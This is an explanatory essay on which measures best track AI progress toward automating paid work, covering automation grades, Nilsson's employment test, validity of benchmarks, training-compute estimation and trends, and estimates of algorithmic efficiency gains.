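# Which measures best track AI progress toward automating human work

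## The target and what a good measure of it must do

Forecasters, economists and governments use measures of AI progress toward automating human work to judge how close machines are to doing most of the jobs that people do for pay. Some measures describe what goes into an AI system, such as training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. Others describe what AI can do, such as a score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule) or the share of the economy's tasks that AI can perform. All of these are proxies, because nobody can directly observe how much human work machines could take over. Forecasters measure something easier and use it to estimate that amount.

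General intelligence is a poor target for a measure, because people can agree about how a machine behaves and still disagree about whether it is intelligent. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* sets out a case that AI already has general intelligence, based on its behaviour, conversation and problem-solving. A reader could accept that whole case and still not know whether a language model can do the job of a paralegal or a roofer. Paid work is a more definite target, though it also needs to be broken down into parts.

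### Three grades of automation

Suppose a hospital pays typists to write up what its doctors dictate. Automating that job is feasible if some system can do it acceptably at any price, competitive if the system does it at least as well as the typists and costs no more, and actual once the hospital has handed the work over to the system. Full automation of work means that automation is competitive for nearly all paid human jobs, so machines could do them at least as well and as cheaply as people.

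Automation may become competitive on price soon after it becomes feasible, or much later. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, thinks it is hard to infer the delay between human-level AI at any price and AI cheap enough that it might replace a human, even if hardware keeps getting cheaper at a regular pace.

Habit, law and organisation separate competitive automation from actual automation. *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) treats proficiency at a task as necessary but not sufficient for automating it, since businesses can take a long time to respond to new technology. In *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, Hernández-Orallo distinguishes what AI will be able to do from what people will allow it to do. He suggests that machines may one day be able to do most of a physician's tasks but never be allowed to, because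 of ethical objections or social pressure.

The grades do not always come in that order, because employment in a job can fall before any machine can do all of it. A restaurant whose customers order on their phones needs fewer people to take orders, but the customers now do part of that work unpaid. Hernández-Orallo calls such cases "incomplete automation".

Forecasts often shift from one grade to another. Frey and Osborne's much-quoted estimate that 47% of jobs were at risk of automation grew out of judgements of feasibility by a small panel of machine-learning experts, who in 2013 marked which of 70 occupations they considered completely automatable. *Skill-driven Recommendations for Job Transition Pathways* (2020) objects that the figure represents a near-term risk to workers only if firms adopt the technology quickly and efficiently, which nobody had shown.

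In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) defined their targets more carefully, but the forecasts they collected still differed widely depending on whether they asked about tasks or occupations. They surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023. They called a single task, such as folding laundry, "feasible" when one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system to do it within a year if it chose to. For work as a whole, they used the competitive standard, under which machines must be better and cheaper than human workers, and told respondents to ignore adoption. The combined forecast of one group gave a 50% chance that machines would meet this standard for every task by 2047, while a second group, asked about every occupation, gave the same chance by 2116.

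The dates are old, but the gap between them is still informative, and it also appeared in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Occupations consist of tasks, so once machines beat people at every task, they should beat them at every occupation then or soon after. Grace and colleagues do not know what explains the difference. Respondents in the occupation group had first thought about particular occupations, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made them more cautious. They may also have pictured more physical work, or forecast adoption despite the instructions. If specialists made that mistake with the definition in front of them, casual readers who see only a headline date could make it too.

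### Nilsson's employment test

Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, proposed in 2005 to measure progress by the fraction of ordinary human jobs that machines can perform acceptably. He meant this "employment test" to replace the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass as human in typed conversation. The Turing test turned out to reward trickery. *How to test for artificial general intelligence* recounts that programs in the Loebner Prize, a competition based on the test, needed to simulate human typing errors to fool the judges. Foresight Institute's *Robo habilis* reproduces Nilsson's passage on the employment test, along with a sample of 22 jobs that runs from dishwasher and roofer's helper to geographer and marriage counsellor. The sample came from America's Job Bank, a list of more than 1,500 jobs according to Nilsson (2008), in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive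 Science*. Nilsson answered colleagues who might find the bar too high by pointing out that humans do all of those jobs.

Nilsson's test measures whether jobs could be automated, regardless of whether employers have automated them. It requires acceptable performance but sets no limit on cost. It covers every kind of paid work, skilled and unskilled, managerial and clerical (Nilsson 2010). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) noted in 2013 that Nilsson first requires programs to perform the jobs and later requires only the capability to automate them, partly because many of today's jobs will probably disappear anyway, as buggy-whip making did.

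Nilsson's goal is attractive partly because the alternatives looked worse. In *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (2012), Adams, Arel and colleagues thought a comprehensive, fine-grained measure of general intelligence was practically impossible, and took Nilsson's goal as the best that researchers could agree on.

As a formula, the test is a weighted average:

F = (w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

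Here n is the number of occupations on the list, aᵢ is 1 if machines can do occupation i acceptably and 0 if they cannot, and wᵢ is occupation i's weight. Nilsson's wording leaves all three unspecified.

The choice of weights alone can change a measure of automation several-fold. In an invented town of 100 workers, 60 are retail salespeople who work 20 hours a week at $20 an hour, 30 are paralegals who work 40 hours at $30, and 10 are surgeons who work 60 hours at $150. Suppose machines can do all the work of exactly one of these occupations.

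| Occupation that machines master | Share of occupations | Share of workers | Share of hours | Share of wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail salesperson | 33% | 60% | 40% | 16% |
| Paralegal | 33% | 30% | 40% | 24% |
| Surgeon | 33% | 10% | 20% | 60% |

Occupations can be weighted by number of workers if the question is how many people might need new work, or by wages if the question is how much of the payroll machines could replace. Equal weights are the hardest to defend, because they count a trade with one practitioner as much as retail sales and make the result depend on how finely a classification divides work into occupations. ESCO, a European classification, has about 3,000 occupations, while the standard American one has a little over 1,000.

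Someone also has to judge whether work is done "acceptably", and an employer, a customer and a licensing board may disagree. Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones* blames early claims that computers had passed the Turing test mainly on unqualified judges. MIRI suggested drawing up a standard list of economically important jobs and writing a vocational exam for each, modelled on the written and driving exams for an American commercial driver's licence. This settles who judges, but it assumes that an exam designed for people is also a valid test of machines.

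The fraction of occupations automated also depends on the year of the list. Brynjolfsson (2022), in *The Turing Trap*, imagines engineers 3,500 years ago who automate all the work their fellow Greeks do. They would score 100% on the employment test of their day but have none of the goods invented since. Brynjolfsson reports that some 60% of people now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940, so machines that could do every job on the 1940 list might still leave most present workers' occupations untouched. If the list is updated every year, the fraction can stay flat while automation proceeds, because automated occupations shrink and drop off while new human ones are added. A sensible version of the measure would include two figures, one for a list from a fixed year and one for the current list.

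### Occupations, jobs and tasks

A job is a position that one person holds. An occupation is a group of jobs with similar work, and a task is a piece of work within an occupation. Nilsson's employment test is coarse because it gives no credit for automating part of an occupation. Brynjolfsson gives the example of radiologists, who read mammograms and do 26 other tasks, including comforting worried patients. A system that only read mammograms, even better than any radiologist, would add nothing to the score on Nilsson's test, but a simple count of tasks would include it as one of 27.

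The count of 27 comes from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks. Its classification sorts more than 1,000 occupational titles into 23 major groups, most of them sectors such as health or construction. Each occupation has a list of short task statements, rated for importance and frequency. Researchers can mark which tasks AI can do, which tasks people use it for, or how much it could speed up each task (an exposure rating). Each method gives a different figure for task coverage, so a writer has to state which one they mean.

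The weighting problem also applies at this level, because O*NET does not record how many hours each task takes. Being able to do every listed task separately is also not the same as being able to do the whole job, because tasks depend on one another.

### From resources to jobs

Each of the measures in common use covers one of four stages in automating work: resources, ability, tasks and jobs. The resources are computing power, data, money and the time of researchers who improve the algorithms. Training turns these into ability. A system with enough ability can do tasks, and a system that can do enough of an occupation's tasks, reliably and at a low enough price, can do the job. Training compute and algorithmic efficiency (how little compute a method needs to reach a fixed level of performance) are measures of resources, and benchmark scores are measures of ability. Exposure ratings and records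 of AI use cover tasks, and the employment test covers jobs.

Anyone who uses computing power to draw conclusions about jobs has to defend the claims that more compute makes AI more capable, that this capability carries over to the tasks people do for pay, and that those tasks add up to jobs.

Researchers disagree about which link deserves the most attention. Hernández-Orallo would measure ability rather than tasks, because success at one task gives little indication of what else a system can do. Computers reached superhuman level at chess in the late 1990s but took some 20 more years to reach it at the board game Go, using a completely different method. The case for measuring tasks is that employers pay for them, and that there is no agreed list of the abilities a job requires. Nilsson wanted general systems that people could teach any of thousands of jobs. If developers had built only such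 systems, the choice between measuring ability and measuring tasks would matter less, because growth in the number of jobs the systems could do would itself be a sign of growing ability.

### Validity

Validity is the degree to which a measure tracks what it is supposed to represent. For example, the public wants to know whether a person will drive safely for years, but a driving examiner can watch that person for perhaps half an hour on local roads.

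Psychologists distinguish several kinds of validity. A test has content validity if it samples the whole range of what matters, which a driving test held only in the town centre does not. It has criterion validity if its scores agree with a separately measured outcome, for instance if candidates who make few mistakes go on to have few crashes. When the outcome comes later, as it does here, this is usually called predictive validity. A test has construct validity if its scores reflect the underlying quality, here driving skill, and not something else such as familiarity with the route.

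A test that is valid for people can be invalid for machines. Examiners assume that a candidate can follow a spoken instruction or tell a child from a postbox, because nearly every adult can. Davis, who contributed to the same OECD project as Hernández-Orallo, warns that test designers made human tests to tell people apart or to judge whether a person is fit for a role, and that the results can mislead when the candidate is an AI system. Ackerman, another contributor, sees a fundamental mismatch between how psychologists assess human ability and the question of whether machines can replace workers. The same objection applies to MIRI's vocational exams.

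Chess is the standard example of a misleading measure of machine ability. In 1958 Allen Newell and his co-authors thought that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect, and as late as 1976 the statistician I. J. Good expected a program of grandmaster strength to bring machine ultra-intelligence very close. Machines later beat the best human players but gained little other ability. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* describes a chess champion that could not even play checkers. Chess skill may be a fair sign of wider ability in a person, but it was not in those programs.

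### Five questions for any measure

A good measure must cover the work that matters. By a rough count, eight of the 22 jobs in Nilsson's sample are mainly manual, so a measure made up of written questions leaves out more than a third of the sample, however high the scores are.

A good measure should show how much work remains. A learner driver who goes from 16 mistakes to eight is not halfway to being safe, because the remaining mistakes may be the dangerous ones and the slowest to fix. A benchmark score that rises from 40% to 80% is hard to interpret for the same reason. A score of 40% on the employment test has a clear meaning once someone has fixed the list and the weights, but the remaining 60% may still take far longer than the part already done.

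A good measure must also be *comparable over time*. If the authorities change the route or pass mark of a driving test, we can learn little about drivers by comparing pass rates from before and after. AI benchmarks change too, as their makers correct faulty questions. The scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts, also changes, and a better scaffold can raise a score when the model is the same.

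A good measure should be hard to game. Learner drivers rehearse the streets around the test centre, which improves their chances of passing more than it improves their driving. The temptation grows with the reward for passing, and AI developers have large rewards for good scores. In an early case, programs competing for the Loebner Prize made deliberate typing errors to seem human. Training compute is harder to game in this way, although a developer can use compute badly.

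A good measure should warn of automation early, but earlier measures give less direct evidence of it. Computing power gives the longest notice because a company can announce it before the model exists, but using it to predict automation requires defending every step in the argument from computing power to jobs. With employment figures, that argument is unnecessary because they reflect automation that has already happened. However, they also reflect everything else that affects hiring, and they come out after workers have lost or kept their jobs.

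## Training compute

Researchers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as multiplications and additions. Developers often don't disclose a model's total, so outsiders have to estimate it. Many public estimates come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps databases of AI models, chips and data centres.

### How researchers estimate it

A language model consists mostly of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It learns from text that the developer has cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token the model first makes a prediction, and this takes about two FLOP per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Training then works backwards through the network to find out how each parameter should change. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* puts this backward pass at about twice the work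 of the prediction, because each layer needs two calculations: how the error depends on the layer's parameters, and how it depends on the layer's inputs. Two FLOP forwards and four backwards make six:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, with a token counted again each time the developer reuses it. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

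6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Epoch AI lists the same figure for one model in Meta's Llama 3 family. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only part of the network, so their parameter count, N, should include only the parameters that a token passes through.

A developer may reveal its hardware but not the size of its model. The estimate then comes from the chips:

C = chips × seconds of training × peak FLOP per second × utilisation

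Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. It falls well short of 100% because chips spend time waiting for data. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives 30–50% as typical for large training runs. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, has a peak speed of about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 of them would take about 18 days to perform the 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP above.

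The two methods agree fairly well on Llama 3.1 405B, a larger Meta model. Epoch estimates 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the model's parameters and data. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports that the final training run took 30.84 million H100-hours. At peak speed, the GPUs would have performed 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in that time, so Epoch's estimate implies a utilisation of 35%.

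When a developer discloses neither, Epoch AI sometimes estimates compute from benchmark scores. It fits a curve to models with known compute, then uses the curve to estimate how much compute would explain the new model's scores. When Epoch tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch assumes that compute raises scores when it makes these estimates, so they are not evidence that it does, and Epoch advises leaving them out of any analysis of that relationship.

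Even careful estimates of training compute have wide margins of error. Epoch intends its "confident" estimates to be accurate within a factor of 3 in either direction, and its "speculative" ones within a factor of 31. At recent growth rates, training compute increases by a factor of 31 in about two years.

### Growth and the largest known runs

Training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in total, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. In September, Epoch AI gave a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold a year. Developers have used more chips at once, trained for longer and bought better chips. Training costs have grown more slowly, at 3.5-fold a year.

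These are some of the largest runs for which Epoch has published a figure, with two older models for comparison:

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Quality of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | about 5 × 10²⁶ | Rests largely on vague public statements by its developer, xAI |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | High precision |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Speculative |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Low precision |
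| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | High precision |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Low precision |

The GPT-4.5 figure is especially doubtful. In a separate estimate of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI assumed that the company trained the model on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At the usual utilisation, that would be 9 × 10²⁵ to 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Even the low end of this range exceeds the figure in the table.

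Several important models have no training compute figure, including OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These are reasoning models, which do extra computing while they work on an answer, so their scores are a poor guide to their training compute. Epoch AI acknowledges in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that data on closed models have been thin since early 2025. In September 2026 it still named Grok 4, a model from 2025, as the largest known training run. Fivefold annual growth would have produced a run of about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP a year after Grok 4, but the public record does not show whether anyone carried one out. The growth rate for the closed models of 2026 is therefore closer to an extrapolation than a measurement.

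### From compute to work in three premises

The case for using training compute to forecast automation has three premises:

1. More compute reliably gives better models.
2. Better models can do more of the work that people do for pay.
3. Forecasters can predict how much compute developers will use.

The evidence that compute improves models is strongest when a developer scales up one design. Researchers can then fit a curve to the scores of small versions and predict how a large one will score. Epoch cites successful predictions for GPT-4 on coding and for Llama 3 on a science test. The relation is looser across different designs. *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) compares models from many developers on two benchmarks. On GPQA Diamond, which consists of very hard multiple-choice science questions, most models trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP did little better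 than guessing. Above that level, scores rose by about 12 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute. On MATH Level 5, which consists of difficult mathematics problems, scores rose by about 17 points per tenfold increase, with much more noise.

If that slope held, fivefold growth in compute would add about eight points a year on GPQA Diamond. But newer models in Denain's data beat older ones that had the same compute, so some of the improvement over time came from better methods. The data also omit many of the best models, such as o1, because nobody had estimated their compute. Companies that can afford the largest runs can usually also afford better data and more researchers, and a correlation between compute and scores cannot separate the effects of these from the effect of compute.

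All of the evidence above concerns test scores, so compute figures don't directly support the premise that better models do more work. One reason for caution is a trial in Epoch AI's *Publications* for November 2026, in which the institute gave six models real tasks from its staff's work. None met its standard for an employee, including the two that led its combined index of benchmark scores.

Compute is easier to forecast than most things in AI, but probably only for a few years ahead. Roughly a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 has come from longer training runs. Their length has grown about 1.4-fold a year, and Epoch AI expects it to reach a practical limit of about nine months around 2027. The supply of chips is another constraint, because the computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year. Leading developers can outpace the industry for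 a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch estimates that Anthropic and OpenAI together had 15–20% of the computing power in operation at the end of 2025. If they quadrupled theirs every year while the world's tripled, they would have around 80% of the total within five years. For their computing power to keep quadrupling after that, the world would have to more than double its spending on AI chips and data centres every year, from a level already close to $1 trillion.

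### GPT-5 and the move to reinforcement learning

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, was better than GPT-4.5 at many useful tasks, such as coding and search, but probably took less compute to train. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) describes it as the first GPT model to use less training compute than its predecessor. Until then, OpenAI had used about 100 times more compute for each whole-number generation than for the one before. On that pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*.

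OpenAI managed this by changing how it spent its compute. Developers first pre-train a model to predict text, then post-train it for particular uses. Post-training now relies heavily on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. Pre-training used to take about 100 times as much compute as post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to get much more out of post-training, and Epoch roughly estimates that these let a developer cut pre-training compute tenfold with no loss of performance. In its illustration, a model that once needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training now needs $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training.

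Ranking OpenAI's two models by training compute would therefore have put them in the wrong order. More broadly, Epoch notes that most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, even though the compute used in the largest runs was growing fivefold a year. The largest runs did not always produce the best models; Meta's very large Llama 4 Behemoth, for example, did not clearly beat its rivals.

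Epoch considers the break temporary. Expanding post-training took little extra compute at first because it started from a small base, and by one estimate developers could increase it tenfold every four months. Once post-training makes up a large part of the total, further increases require larger runs again. Epoch therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, which led Epoch's combined index in September 2026 according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The prediction is hard to check because there is no public estimate of the model's training compute.

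Reinforcement learning also makes training compute harder to define. The formula 6 × N × D assumes that every token goes forwards and backwards through the network once. In reinforcement learning, the model also generates its attempts, which takes only forward passes. Developers can use a large model to write training data for a smaller one, and Epoch considers it unclear whether the smaller model's total should include the compute used to train the larger one.

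### DeepSeek-V3 and the cost of experiments

DeepSeek-V3 is a strong model from a Chinese company that had limited access to advanced chips. Its final training run took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, about an eleventh of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. Better hardware does not explain the gap, because the H800 has the same peak speed as the H100 and slower connections between chips. Assuming 30–50% utilisation, the run used roughly 3–5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than the 70-billion-parameter model in the worked example.

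Josephson attributes DeepSeek's efficiency to methods including a mixture of experts, a more efficient way to store information about earlier text, and lower-precision arithmetic. A raw FLOP count misses such efficiency gains. Josephson still considers compute important because the most valuable of these methods work best at large scale, and developers need a lot of compute to discover and test them.

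The 2.788 million hours also leave out everything DeepSeek did before the final run. Developers try out ideas at smaller scales, generate data and train models that they never release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs made up 9.6% of spending on research and development compute at OpenAI in 2024, and 22.6% and 12.3% at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai. Final runs' share of FLOP is probably somewhat higher, since experiments tend to use chips less efficiently.

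A company can greatly expand its research while its final training runs stay the same size or shrink. OpenAI's projected spending on computing for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, and Epoch thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included. GPT-5 is easier to reconcile with the premise that more compute gives better models if "compute" means all the computing a developer uses for research. But that total is harder to assign to any one model, and few companies publish it.

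### Compute for running AI workers

A developer trains a model once, but every use of the model takes more compute, called inference compute. The amount of inference compute available limits how many copies of the model can work at once.

Running the 70-billion-parameter model takes about two FLOP per parameter for each token, a third of what training takes. The compute used to train it on 15 trillion tokens could run it for 45 trillion. If an AI worker processes 100 tokens a second over a working year of 2,000 hours, it processes 720 million tokens a year, so the training compute could run 62,500 such workers for a year. The speed is invented, and the real number of workers would be lower because chips usually achieve lower utilisation running models than training them.

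Training compute helps determine which tasks a model can do, so it mainly affects whether automation is feasible. Inference compute affects the price of each hour of AI work, and therefore whether automation is competitive, as well as how much automation can happen. A hospital that wants to replace its typists needs a model that can transcribe dictation and enough affordable chips to run that model all day. A forecaster estimating how many jobs machines could take over next year should look at inference capacity first.

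Developers already spend heavily on inference. OpenAI split its computing about evenly between research and inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), whereas research had the larger share in 2024. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the hourly price of an AI chip had risen by about 30% that year. It also warned of a likely shortage of computing, especially for AI agents that work through long documents and histories. Ordinary users might then have to use smaller models, while the best ones go to whoever pays most.

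FLOP are also a rough measure of inference capacity, because the speed of a running model depends heavily on memory and the connections between chips. The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year by an Epoch index that includes both factors, while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

### The case for counting compute

Compute has advantages over other measures. It is physical, so outsiders can count much of it without the developer's help. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, a profile of a data centre in Memphis, uses satellite and drone images, the size of the cooling equipment and company disclosures to estimate that the site had computing power equal to 1.1 million H100s in August 2026. Large data centres take about two years to build, so construction sites give early warning of new capacity. Meta's Hyperion, for instance, should have computing power equal to 3.7 million H100s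 by January 2028.

A FLOP count also has no maximum, and its meaning changes little over time, so researchers can compare models from 2010 and 2025 on one scale. Epoch does this and finds that training compute has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010. The comparison is imperfect because Epoch counts low-precision operations the same as any others. Inflating the count is expensive, because the developer has to pay for the extra compute.

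These advantages apply more to data centres than to training runs. Satellite images can show a building, but not how much of the computing inside goes to a final training run, to experiments or to customers. Outsiders depend on the company to disclose that. Compute is therefore an early and hard-to-fake measure of the industry's capacity, but figures for a particular model often come late, if at all, and have a wide margin of error.

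### What a FLOP count leaves out

Models with similar training compute can be good for different jobs. Epoch believes that OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2, which generate video, each took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, as GPT-4 did. GPT-4 can draft a letter for a paralegal and Sora cannot, because their training data and design differ. The number of FLOP does not reflect this difference in ability.

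If a company announces a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, a hospital that wants to use the model for dictation still can't tell whether it will get drug names right, how often someone will have to check its work, or whether an hour of dictation will cost less than a typist's wage. The figure is even less useful to a roofing firm, which would also need a robot that can climb a ladder. To predict job automation from training compute, a forecaster also has to assume how much compute each kind of work requires, and the FLOP count doesn't provide that.

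## Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

Researchers express improvements in method, such as those behind DeepSeek-V3, as a compute-equivalent gain. This is the compute an old method needs to reach some level of performance, divided by the compute a new method needs to reach the same level:

compute-equivalent gain = C(old) / C(new)

The 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example took 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. If a new method produced an equally good model with 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, its gain would be 3.

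Effective compute is training compute multiplied by this gain. A developer who used the full 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP with the new method would have an effective compute of 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, because the old method would have needed that much to produce a model as good. The measure is useful because it puts larger training runs and better methods on one scale. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies it to OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-4. Training compute grew about 10,000-fold between them, and threefold annual gains over four years multiply that by about 80, so effective compute grew roughly 800,000-fold.

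The same work estimates that effective compute is currently growing more than tenfold a year from pre-training alone, and more than 30-fold with post-training. The extra factor of three is an informal estimate from Anthropic. Anson Ho points out in an essay for Epoch AI that the company gave no reasoning for it.

### Separating better methods from more compute

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use a simple statistical model to divide AI progress between more compute and better methods. They first combine scores on 38 benchmarks into one capability number, C, by the method behind Epoch's Capabilities Index. They then assume:

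C = k × log(F) + b

F is training compute and log is the natural logarithm. The slope k is how much capability, C, rises for a given proportional increase in compute, and b is the quality of the methods. Progress in methods raises b, which gives a higher C for the same compute.

Comparing large and small models from the same family gives an estimate of k, because these models share their algorithms and data and differ mainly in compute. Three families of Meta's Llama models give an average k of 0.168. With k fixed, each model's score and compute give its b, and among the leading models b rose by 0.297 a year. If b rises by 0.297 and C stays the same, k × log(F) must fall by 0.297, so log(F) falls by 0.297 / 0.168 = 1.77. The compute needed for a given capability therefore falls by a factor of e^1.77, or about 6, each year.

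Small changes in k greatly change the estimated annual gain, because k is in an exponent. The Llama 2 family's k of 0.20 implies a gain of about fourfold a year, while Llama 3.1's k of 0.12 implies about 20-fold. A low k means that compute does little for capability, so more of the improvement is attributed to methods. Ho and colleagues give a range of 1 to 50 across the families. The central figure of 6 depends on a slope fitted to just 12 models, all from one company.

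### Five estimates

In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown made an early estimate of gains in algorithmic efficiency for image recognition. According to Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, they rebuilt 15 popular open-source models and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, a network from 2012. For language models, the usual reference is a 2024 paper by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, who fitted a statistical model to data on hundreds of systems.

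*The Price of Progress* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, starts from the price of running a model of a given quality. It covers only open models, to exclude price cuts due to competition, and divides out the fall in hardware prices. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher found, for each of several capability levels, the models that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. He drew a line through these models and read the yearly gain from its slope.

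| Estimate | What became cheaper | Period | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Training a match for AlexNet | 2012–2019 | 1.7x (44x in total) |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pre-training a language model to a fixed standard | 2012–2023 | 3x (1.5–64x) |
| Ho and colleagues | Training to a fixed combined benchmark score | To 2025 | 6x (1–50x) |
| *The Price of Progress* | Running an open model of fixed quality, with hardware savings removed | To 2025 | 3x |
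| MIRI | The cheapest training run to reach a fixed index score | 2023–2025 | 16x (median) or 60x (weighted mean) |

The two estimates of 3x don't confirm each other, because one is about training models and the other is about running them. A method can improve one without improving the other. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) argues that the estimates' agreement is a coincidence.

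Measured efficiency gains also depend on the performance level chosen as the target. Later methods seem to save little when the target is easy, because early methods can reach it with a little more compute. The gain looks huge for a hard target, which early methods might need an enormous amount of compute to reach, or might never reach. Estimates differ even within image recognition, where Hernandez and Brown found gains of 1.7x a year and a later study by Erdil and Besiroglu found about 2.5x. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, a forecasting tool that uses the 2.5x figure, includes a separate adjustment because progress in image recognition may not carry over to other kinds of AI.

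Scher's method is especially sensitive to individual models because each line passes through only a few points. Ho notes that one of the lines implies a gain of 30,000x a year. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. Extending that one-month gain over a year would give 5¹²x, or about 240 million x. Scher guards against such results by taking a median or a weighted mean, but he chose the weights himself. Overall, he expected a 20x gain over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x.

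The statistical models have a different weakness. The 2024 paper assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. But the companies with the most compute may also have the best methods, so the model can attribute the effect of one to the other. Parker Whitfill argues that this bias could be large in either direction, and that the true rate of growth might be as much as nine times slower than the paper's estimate. Ho, who led the paper, calls this potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal". His best guess, with post-training included, is about 10x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x.

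### Catch-up and the frontier

Scher measures catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to match what an earlier model could do. Frontier progress happens when a new model can do more than any earlier one. Catch-up can be much faster because later developers can learn from the earlier model.

The main way to do this is distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of Google's BERT and took about 3% as much compute to train. By the definition above, that is a compute-equivalent gain of more than 30, although the 3% doesn't include the compute used to train BERT itself.

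The definition of effective compute therefore fails for distillation. If the largest model so far took 10²⁵ FLOP to train, distillation may let a developer copy most of its abilities with 3 × 10²³ FLOP. But a developer who uses 10²⁵ FLOP for distillation won't necessarily get a model equal to one trained with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, because no such model exists to learn from.

Ho and colleagues excluded models they knew to be distilled from their main estimate of 6x. When they included those models, the estimate was close to that, at about 5x. This suggests distillation doesn't explain all of the measured progress, although developers often don't say which models they distilled.

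### Gains that depend on scale

If efficiency improves tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Their designs do not look different enough to explain a gain that large. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace the overall efficiency gain to particular inventions, starting from the 2024 paper's estimate that methods had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

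Researchers ran ablation experiments on a small transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. They swapped one modern component at a time for an older one and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token. Moving the step that keeps the network's internal numbers stable to a better position reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.87. A better rule for adjusting parameters reduced it by a factor of 1.67, and a newer way of representing word order by 1.44. Most other changes had smaller effects.

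Together, the tested changes gave a 7.9x efficiency gain at this scale, including the switch to transformers from LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time. Multiplying in published estimates for three untested changes brought the total to about 76x: 2x for mixtures of experts, 3x for better datasets and 1.6x for better ways of splitting text into tokens. A factor of about 290 remained unexplained.

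Next they trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes to see whether the gain changed with scale. For both designs, part of the loss is unavoidable because text is never fully predictable, and the rest falls as a power of compute. Tenfold more compute removes about 19% of the avoidable loss in a transformer (exponent 0.093) and 14% in an LSTM (exponent 0.067), so the transformer's advantage grows with scale. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to 2017 compute levels gives an advantage of about 77x. A transformer with older components improved with scale almost as fast as a modern one, so the gains from newer components are roughly the same at every size.

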